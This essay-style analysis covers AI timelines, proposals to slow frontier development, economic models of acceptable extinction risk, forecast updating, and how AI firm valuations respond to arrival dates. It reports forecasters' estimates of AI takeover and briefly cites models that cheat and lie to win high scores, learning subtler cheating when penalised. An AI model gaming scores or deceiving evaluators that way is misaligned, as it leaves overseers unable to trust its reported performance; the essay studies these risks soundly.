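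Amodei is far more optimistic about research than McAleese. In McAleese's model, two extra years lower the risk by about two percentage points. To halve the risk in two years, research would have to remove about 29% of the remaining risk each year, compared with the 2% in the table above. Amodei is optimistic because researchers now have models worth studying. That could easily make research more productive in 2026 than in 2022, but it would need to be about fifteen times as productive, and he doesn't estimate the increase.

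Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks they need, so he concludes that a domestic slowdown will not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that the right choices can make the risks very small.

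The two men disagree about China and about how hard alignment is. The second disagreement probably matters more, because the American lead might nearly cover two years of alignment work, but ten years would require an agreement that includes China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good operations and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable.

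The measures in the November essay would delay AI progress by less than the "year or two". Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. In the group's model, keeping this up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

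Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost at a loss for words over the offer of 14 days. He had already compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when only stopping would be safe. After the November essay, he corrected the 50 to 85. His comparison works if the edge is close and nothing the driver learns on the way can help. Amodei's case depends on researchers learning more as they approach the danger, which would make slowing down somewhat useful even without stopping.

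Other critics doubt the motive. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A company's motive affects whether it would keep its promises about the extra time, even if its argument is correct. Embedded evaluators are meant to address this problem, and Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI.

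Governments have been less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's November essay welcomes a hotline between the US and China for reporting incidents. This is much less than an agreement on the pace of AI development, but it would make small accidents more useful as warnings.

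### How much risk is worth accepting

So far, this section has considered only catastrophe. Delay also postpones any benefits of AI, including cures that would then come too late for some people now alive. Economists therefore ask how much risk a society should accept in return for those benefits.

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, transformative AI never takes over, there is no extinction risk from AI, and consumption grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the economy. If it is aligned, growth jumps to, say, 30% a year, and if it is misaligned, everyone dies at once. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the two futures have equal expected value:

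p = 1 − W₀ / W_A

Here W₀ is the total discounted well-being without AI and W_A the total with aligned AI. Well-being in a year with consumption C follows the standard formula u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ). A higher θ means that extra consumption loses value faster as consumption rises and that people are more averse to risk. With future well-being discounted at 3% a year, the results are very sensitive to θ.

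| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The text of the paper gives 0.0028% for θ = 1.5, but its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) When θ is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, so enough growth can compensate for almost any gamble. When θ is above 1, well-being can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so a society already near that ceiling has little to gain from a gamble that could destroy it. Growiec and Prettner report that the economist Chad Jones made the same distinction in 2024, in work that treats the development of AI as a single gamble. They prefer a value above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support, but warn that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to the extinction of humanity.

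The acceptable risk depends as much on how close people already are to maximum well-being as on θ. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. At θ = 1.5, this puts present well-being above 99% of its maximum. If the ratio is 25, the same formulas give an acceptable risk of about 13% instead of 0.28%. The very low figures are therefore less reliable than their decimal places suggest, though the gap between θ = 1 and θ = 2 remains large.

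At θ = 1, a society with a lower discount rate accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction (69% at a rate of 1%, compared with 34% at 5%), because most of the reward lies in the future. If extinction would come only long after AI takes over, a lower discount rate makes society less willing to accept the risk. At a 3% discount rate and θ = 1.5, society would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

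These thresholds compare building AI now with never building it, so even people who would accept a large risk rather than give up AI can have good reason to delay it and reduce the risk first. When θ = 1, for example, society would accept a risk of up to 45%. If the present risk is 20%, extending the same formulas to allow a one-year wait, with growth at 1.75% during that year, shows that waiting is better if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. McAleese's guess of one point a year is just above this figure, and the reduction Amodei hopes research will bring is well above it.

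In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the most direct work on timing, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view). All of them will die without much better medicine, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with the help of an aligned superintelligence, building it raises their life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Bostrom has said that he doesn't mean such a figure as an acceptable level of risk, because the simplest calculation leaves out how the gains are distributed, among other things. His fuller models include safety progress, discounting and the diminishing value of extra years.

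The best delay under McAleese's formula depends heavily on whose lives count. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Someone who cares only about getting as many living people as possible safely past the arrival of superintelligence would include those deaths in *h*, along with the 0.09% from other catastrophes. The best delay then falls from about 120 years to about 25, even though no belief about AI has changed. Someone who also counts future generations will treat an ordinary death very differently from extinction, because only extinction prevents all later lives.

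For many of his cases, Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes it. Amodei's reason for slowing down in 2026 and not in 2023 is similar, since both want the pause to come when there is an advanced system to study. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned to examine timing from an impersonal view, which aims at minimising existential risk, but set it aside. His conclusions therefore don't address the question for someone whose main concern is humanity's long-term survival.

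The people who decide when to launch may also value the outcome differently from everyone else. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies are unusually tolerant of existential risk. If so, better safety techniques may lead them to launch earlier instead of more safely, which would undo part of what researchers gain from a delay.

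## What slower-than-expected progress should do to a risk estimate

If later arrival is safer, each year that passes without transformative AI should lower the estimated risk. Forecasters can calculate the reduction from their own estimates. Even years before the predicted date, slow progress can also weaken the reasoning behind a short timeline.

### Years that pass without arrival

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, and gives a 30% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2029. If it doesn't arrive by then, the forecaster drops that 30% and divides the probabilities for later years by 70%, so that they add up to 100%.

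| Arrival | Conditional risk | Probability, start of 2027 | Contribution to total risk | Probability, start of 2030 | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 30% | 30% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| 2030–2035 | 20% | 30% | 6 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| 2036–2100 | 10% | 40% | 4 | 57.1% | 5.7 |
| Total | | 100% | 19% | 100% | 14.3% |

Total risk falls from 19% to about 14% because the most dangerous period has passed. The contribution from 2030–2035 rises because arrival in those years is now more likely. If the conditional risk were 20% in every period, three years without arrival would leave the total unchanged at 20%.

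That last result depends on the forecaster being sure of arrival. Suppose half of the 40% assigned to 2036–2100 is assigned to "never" instead. With a flat conditional risk of 20%, the total risk falls from 16% in 2027 to 14.3% in 2030, because "never" has become more likely.

The 20% for 2030–2035 already accounted for the three extra years of research, so the forecaster should not lower the risk again because those years have passed. The 20% should change only if the research went better or worse than the forecaster expected.

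The median arrival date moves much more than the risk. If arrival is equally likely in each year of a given period, the median in this example moves from the end of 2033 to early 2044, so three years without arrival push it back by about ten. The same will happen to some real forecasts. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If the first date passes without such AI and he changes nothing else, his median will move from 2034 to about 2039 or 2040.

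### Slow progress as evidence against a theory

People usually have a theory behind their timeline. Say the forecaster in the example gives equal weight to two theories. The probabilities of arrival in the three periods are 50%, 40% and 10% on the fast theory, and 10%, 20% and 70% on the slow one. Averaging the two gives the 30%, 30% and 40% in the table.

The probability of three years passing without arrival was 50% under the fast theory and 90% under the slow one, so the weight on the fast theory should fall from 50% to 36%. The rescaling in the table already includes this change, so a forecaster who rescales the combined timeline and then also lowers the weight on the fast theory counts the same evidence twice.

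Evidence about the pace of progress is different because it can arrive long before the predicted date. Suppose AI systems improve slowly in early 2027. If this had a 20% chance under the fast theory and an 80% chance under the slow theory, the weight on the fast theory drops from 50% to 20%, and total risk falls from 19% to 16% almost at once. If the chances were 50% and 60%, the weight drops only to 45% and the risk to 18.5%. The size of the update depends on how much the probability of slow progress differs between the theories, so people need to write down what each theory predicts before they see the results.

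These figures are based on the assumption that the danger depends only on the date superintelligence arrives. One reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 forum essay discussed below, argued that slow progress is evidence for longer timelines but says little about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. The reader described two kinds of slow progress that would be reassuring. If each advance needed even more computing power than today's trend suggests, the first superintelligences would depend on huge data centres and few copies could run at once. If algorithms improved more slowly even though capable coding software was in wide use, AI would probably also be slow to improve itself. Either finding would be a reason to lower the estimate of how dangerous superintelligence will be, as well as to expect it later.

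### Why a stall after 2030 would say more

Many short timelines rely on computing power growing very fast. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 20% chance of being enough for transformative AI, if the previous ones were not. The time needed to reach an even chance of arrival is then about six years if computing power grows tenfold every two years, but about 31 years if growth slows to tenfold every ten years.

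If a weak model is released while spending is still rising, a believer in short timelines can reasonably wait for the several increases in computing power still to come. If the growth ends without transformative AI, most of the increases that made an early date likely will already have happened. Slower progress after that point would not itself distinguish short timelines from longer ones, because both theories predict it. The stronger evidence would be how little the whole build-up had achieved. An early stall would also be strong evidence if computing power kept growing tenfold and capabilities hardly improved, because it would be hard to explain that by anything except poor returns from computing power.

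Another reader of the essay expects growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if transformative AI has not arrived, with growth in capital expenditure slowing by mid-2028. The reader thinks algorithmic progress would slow too, because AI companies mostly find better algorithms by running more experiments. Alexander expects a computing bottleneck earlier, in about 2028.

Slower-than-expected progress can also make a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked what another year of data would do, the AI Futures Project replied that longer timelines spread the uncertainty over more years.

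### GPT-5 and the later dates of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It set benchmark records, but bugs and the sudden withdrawal of older models spoiled the launch, and many users thought it was a step backward in daily use, according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete by the reporter who covered the aftermath for *MIT Technology Review*. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

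Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a much smaller change. He measured progress by the time horizon used by METR, a group that tests AI capabilities. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was not that fast, but the horizon had still been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

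He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The evidence also counted against the opposite theory, that progress would level off soon after GPT-4. He saw a reasonable case that the evidence from 2025 should have raised the probability for 2033, though he thought other considerations outweighed it.

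He took ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and moved half of them to the next four years. With the conditional risks from the example above (30%, 20% and 10%, which are not his), his revision lowers total risk from 17.5% to 16%. The reduction is modest, as was the surprise, and it is far from the refutation that Sacks and Krishnan announced.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model, since OpenAI might have cared more about making GPT-5 cheap to run than about making it impressive. The objection has some merit, but Greenblatt was relying on the whole year's trend.

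The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also moved its dates. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of its forecasters' medians for AGI, defined as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 figures are derived from the group's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
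|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025, so it moved more than three years later in twelve months. The passing of 2025 explains little of this. Even if he had given arrival that year a 15% chance (an assumed figure), ruling that year out would have moved his median only to his old 57.5% point, probably less than a year later. Most of the change came from arguments and evidence. In February he cited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and in August he cited a conversation with Greenblatt.

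Lifland's revisions are even weaker evidence that AI progress had slowed. He attributed the July revision partly to corrections to the group's forecasting model, and the November one to early results from its replacement. Someone who lowered a risk estimate because Lifland's median was now four years later would have been reacting largely to better modelling.

Newspapers made the change look bigger. The *Guardian*'s article, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline for doom. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the same article, the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034 and no longer included a date for humanity's destruction. The AI Futures Project objected that the *Guardian* and others had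 compared the year it once thought most likely, 2027, with a different statistic from its new model, and had presented the results of Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The most likely year in a skewed forecast can be well before the median, so switching from one to the other can make the forecast look later even if it hasn't changed.

### The shorter dates of 2026

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. The method is to write a detailed scenario, check later whether events are roughly following it, and then adjust the forecast for the difference in speed. Progress on the quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

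In the scenario, AI advances from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly, so it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how the group combined its measures. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of those fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, had found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions only about a month late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had also removed some older predictions, so part of the increase may come from the new selection and not from faster progress. By all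 these estimates, events are still moving in the scenario's direction at more than half its speed, which makes it hard to dismiss the scenario as fantasy.

By April 2026, both men had moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives several reasons. METR had released a new version of its test, and new models had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half, down from their earlier median of five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

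Other people reversed course too. A forecaster who had published an update after GPT-5 corrected their description of their views and admitted that these were not very stable on reflection. In the comments on the April update, a reader then asked the forecaster whether their timelines were now shorter than at the start of 2025.

The shift toward shorter timelines sped up in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that a new METR report led many people to reconsider their timelines, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that enormous changes may come within months rather than years. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that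 an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

### Whether risk estimates moved with the dates

*MIT Technology Review* interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, but they were as worried as before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify a large effort. Jeffrey Ladish, another researcher, was glad of the extra time.

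If AI timelines lengthen slightly, the risk estimate should fall only slightly, as Greenblatt's figures showed, though critics might see so small a change as stubbornness. Russell's and Toner's remarks are also about whether the danger deserves attention, which it can still do at a lower probability.

In September 2025, Nathan Young lowered his risk estimate from 5% to about 1% (Young, 2025, *My AI Vibes are Shifting*). He called the change a matter of "vibes" and wrote it up in half an hour. One of his reasons was that AGI timelines seemed to be getting longer, leaving more time for regulation. Later dates alone can hardly justify a fivefold reduction. In the example at the start of this section, moving every possible arrival to 2036 or later would lower the risk from 19% to 10%, a cut of less than half. Young's other reasons must therefore account for much of his change. He thought that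 AI revenue was spreading among more companies, which would make them easier to govern, and that the public was coming to dislike AI.

Kokotajlo's estimate was 70% in July 2026, by which time his dates were moving earlier again. Hamamoto (2026) explains that this is Kokotajlo's probability of a huge catastrophe in which AI systems take control, not of human extinction, as many people who saw the headline assumed. How AI is developed seems to matter more to him than when. His group's Plan A is an international agreement under which countries slow down and verify each other's AI programmes. According to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of an interview, he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. The two outcomes may not be identical, but the gap between 70% and 15% is far too large for a few years' delay to explain. A technical slowdown that only moved his median date later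 should therefore lower his estimate much less than Plan A would.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). If a year passes with no takeover and he learns nothing else, those estimates imply about a 44% chance of one in the next two years. A 2027 without a takeover would therefore be weak evidence that he was wrong.

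In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) bases his alarm partly on timelines and partly on models that cheat and lie to get high scores, and that sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them. This behaviour is evidence about conditional risk, and would remain so even if progress stalled. But anyone who raises a risk estimate only because timelines have shortened by two years should be willing to lower it by a similar amount when they lengthen by two years. Someone whose worry stayed the same in 2025 and grew in 2026 is being consistent only if something besides timelines changed, as it did for Christiano.

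### Fixing the test in advance

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed in mid-2025 that if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did then, people worried about AI should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. It compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction given in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a set level.

A stop-loss order works because it specifies a price, but the essay's author admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". Readers also objected to the choice of 2028. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not contradict them. The reader who expects growth in computing power to slow by around 2030 suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, which fits the argument about stalls better. But waiting until then would mean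 ignoring useful evidence from the years between, and the same reader expected large updates over the next five years.

A single date can do little to settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Someone who trusts them equally in late 2026 and takes Kokotajlo's figure as 55% should lower the weight on Kokotajlo's view from 50% to 36% if there is no intelligence explosion before 2029. It would take several such results, or better measures, to decide between them.

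It is more useful to track measures on which short timelines make definite predictions. The thresholds for slow progress below are illustrative.

| Measure | What forecasters expect | What would count as slow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up coding at AI companies | From 2 times in August 2026 to about 6 times a year later, on Kokotajlo's medians | Below 3 times in August 2027 | Estimates of the 2026 value run from 1.04 to 4 |
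| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 4 to 4.5 months | Doubling every 7 months or more, as in the longer record | The tasks may be too short to test the best models |
| Revenue of the leading AI developer | Growth of 5 to 7 times a year | Less than 3 times | Prices and sales effort also affect it |
| Games and household tasks, from Erdil | By the end of 2027, AI wins any game on the Steam platform, and robots fold laundry at about human speed | Neither happens | AI could automate research before it masters physical work |

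The coding measure bears most directly on automated AI research, but it is the hardest to agree on. In the August update, the lowest estimate comes from a METR study, and METR thought it was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The highest comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate their own gains. Without an agreed way to measure the speed-up, each side could claim in 2027 that it was right. Erdil's predictions are valuable because he expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, so if AI falls short of even his expectations, progress will have been slow by a moderate standard.

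For another warning sign, one reader of the 2028 essay suggested watching whether companies are still willing in 2027 and 2028 to start building training systems that draw five gigawatts. If they aren't, forecasters would know before 2030 that growth in computing power was about to slow.

Some people have begun to record their predictions properly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose participants forecast the year's results, and a 2026 survey followed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still undecided, and it states what evidence would reverse each verdict. The 2028 essay needed a similar list. Judging by 2026, that essay's condition will probably not be met anyway, because coding agents alone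 have already changed a good deal since mid-2025.

### The charge that short timelines never fail

Sceptics suspect that believers will always find a reason to wait a little longer. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* accused technology executives of revising their predictions so that the breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. The 2028 essay compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise for ever.

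A forecaster can in good faith keep predicting that transformative AI is the same number of years away. Someone who gives it a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived will always have a median between six and seven years away. But this forecast can be tested, because it implies only a 12% chance that 20 years will pass without transformative AI. Sceptics can fairly ask such forecasters to add up the probabilities they gave to the years already gone.

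Kokotajlo's record doesn't fit the charge, because he has revised his forecast in both directions. His median was about 52 years away in 2018, less than five at the end of 2022, two and a half in January 2025 and nearly five a year later. One reader of the 2028 essay also changed their mind both ways. In the mid-2000s this reader predicted superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, then gave up that forecast by 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and returned to it after the technology appeared. Executives with products to sell may behave differently, so their predictions deserve less trust.

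The sceptics make a stronger point when they ask what would excuse a failed forecast. The 2028 essay points out that if 2027 passes uneventfully, people could say that *AI 2027* prevented its own prediction by going viral. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now leave out deliberate slowdowns, which makes them clearer but also allows any such slowdown to be used as an excuse. The group could limit this problem by stating beforehand which pauses or laws would count and how many months of delay each could explain, so that a two-week pause in training could not be used to excuse a two-year miss.

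The next clear test comes at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI from late 2022 to January 2025. He gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by then, so if it doesn't, that one miss will be weak evidence against him as a forecaster.

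## How the value of an AI firm depends on the arrival date

If 2027 ends without AGI, AI companies will have paid for another year of computing power without the revenue that AGI was supposed to bring.

Suppose a firm will be worth W when transformative AI arrives in T years and loses L a year until then. At a yearly discount rate r, its value today is

V = W / (1 + r)^T − [L / (1 + r) + L / (1 + r)^2 + … + L / (1 + r)^T]

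The first term is the present value of the successful business, and the bracket is the present value of the losses its owners must cover while they wait. The table uses a business worth 1,000 on arrival, losses of 50 a year and a discount rate of 10%.

| Years until arrival | Present value of the business | Present value of the losses | Value of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 751 | 124 | 627 |
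| 5 | 621 | 190 | 431 |
| 8 | 467 | 267 | 200 |
| 10 | 386 | 307 | 78 |
| 12 | 319 | 341 | −22 |

A delay in arrival from three years to five lowers the firm's value by 31%. Without the losses, the same delay would lower it by only 17%. If arrival is more than about eleven and a half years away, the owners would do better to close the firm.

Delay reduces a firm's value more when the discount rate is higher. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that investors require a return of 15% a year on AI capital. At that rate, the two-year delay reduces the firm's value by 39%.

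Anthropic isn't losing money in this way, but it has fixed commitments that could have a similar effect. In October 2026 it filed its S-1, the prospectus a company publishes before selling shares to the American public. It made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its reported net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year came mostly from revaluing notes as the company's own value rose. He puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power, some of which run until 2045, at roughly $800 billion.

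Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and at risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was roughly $5.6 billion judging by its six- and nine-month totals.

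### When uncertainty about the date raises the value

A later arrival date lowers an AI firm's value, but uncertainty about the date can raise it. A payment of $1 on arrival, discounted at a continuous rate of 8%, is worth e^(−0.08t) today if arrival is t years away. If arrival is certain to come in ten years, the payment is worth $0.449. If arrival is equally likely to come in five years or fifteen, the payment is worth $0.486, the average of $0.670 and $0.301, because arriving five years early adds more value than arriving five years late removes.

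The firm in the first example also gains from uncertainty. It is worth 145 if arrival is equally likely in year five or year fifteen, compared with 78 if arrival is certain in year ten. But the higher value assumes that somebody will pay for fifteen years of losses. If the firm has money for only twelve years, it can survive until year ten but not until year fifteen. If arrival comes in year fifteen, the firm will have spent all its money and earned nothing, so its value with the uncertain date falls to 45.

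The gain also depends on keeping the average date the same. The claim in the first section was worth less under the long-tailed timeline than under the narrow one with the same median, because much of the tail fell after the claim expired. A late arrival may also be worth less to a firm if its rivals have used the extra years to catch up.

### Why share prices barely reflect extinction

Investors could not spend dividends or sell shares after human extinction, so a share's price mainly reflects what the firm would earn if people survive. If arrival carries a probability *x* of immediate extinction, the first term of the formula becomes (1 − x)W / (1 + r)^T. The losses stay the same because the owners pay them before they know the outcome.

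Suppose the risk of extinction is 30% if AI arrives in three years and 20% if it arrives in five. The firm is then worth 402 in the first case and 307 in the second. The delay costs shareholders 24%, even though it cuts the risk by a third. They would break even only if the delay cut the risk to about 5%. This calculation includes the value of their shares but not the value they place on their own survival. In the extension of Growiec and Prettner's model described earlier, a far smaller reduction in risk was enough to justify a year's delay. Someone who judged a slowdown by its effect on AI shares would badly underestimate its value to the public.

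Investors who think the market is ignoring the risk of extinction can't easily profit from correcting prices. An investor who sells AI shares short, which is a bet that their price will fall, can't collect any winnings after extinction. The bet pays off only if other investors become frightened before then. Moving money into other long-lived assets doesn't help either, since extinction would make those useless too. The investor can spend more now, and the next section covers how that affects interest rates.

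Anthropic can therefore warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and still expect a value above $1 trillion, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. A 10% chance of extinction on arrival, the bottom of Hubinger's range for the next decade, lowers the expected payoff by only 10%.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, published before the filing, includes a mock version of such a warning, about the collapse of civilisation. A collapse would leave survivors, who would need whatever wealth they had left. Investors who fear one therefore have reason to pay less for shares that would lose their value in it and more for assets that would keep it.

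The economist Robert Barro counted 60 economic disasters in 35 countries during the twentieth century in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets*, a rate of 1.7% a year for each country. Output per person fell by between 15% and 64% in these disasters. Shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation in the Great Depression, while short-term government bills gained 7.5%. Both did badly in the world wars.

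In Barro's model, money is worth more to people when they have less of it. With a risk aversion of 4, the higher of the two values he uses, an extra dollar is worth about four times as much after consumption falls by 29%, the average size of his disasters, and sixteen times as much after it halves. The extra yearly return that investors require on shares over bills would rise by about 0.9 percentage points if every disaster cut output by 29%, and by about 7.7 points if every disaster halved it. Barro himself uses the whole range of sizes. Extinction doesn't continue this pattern, because the extra return comes from how badly survivors need money, and extinction leaves no survivors.

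Survivable AI disasters might affect share prices much more than extinction does, but there is little evidence yet that they do. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk, then tests whether firms more exposed to each type earn different returns. It finds consistent results only for misinformation. Results for the category that includes job losses and inequality are inconsistent, possibly because it combines harms that affect firms in opposite ways.

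### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some investors may want AI shares even at a high price, because the shares would pay well if AI took their jobs. Chen (2026) models this motive in *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents produced the paper's analysis, code and prose, except for the preface and most of one appendix, which he wrote. He also wrote a page and a half of specifications and a set of tests, and corrected a few errors by hand.

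The model contains a typical household and a group of AI owners. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, defined here as a sudden jump in AI productivity that takes away much of the household's income. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by only 20%. AI shares are useful as insurance because they pay most when the household is poorest.

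The household can't insure itself fully because much of the AI wealth belongs to founders, or to firms that are unlisted or don't exist yet. If it could buy a share of all this wealth, most of the premium would disappear. Under the model's formula, a household that kept its full share of consumption would pay only about 4% more for each dollar of AI dividends. By this argument, Anthropic's listing could slightly reduce the premium on AI shares that are already listed, because it would give the public access to some of this wealth.

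The next table gives the model's price-dividend ratios, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
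| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk reduces the premium, because insurance against lost income is worthless to people who don't survive. Higher government payments to people who lose income would also reduce it, by leaving them with less to insure against.

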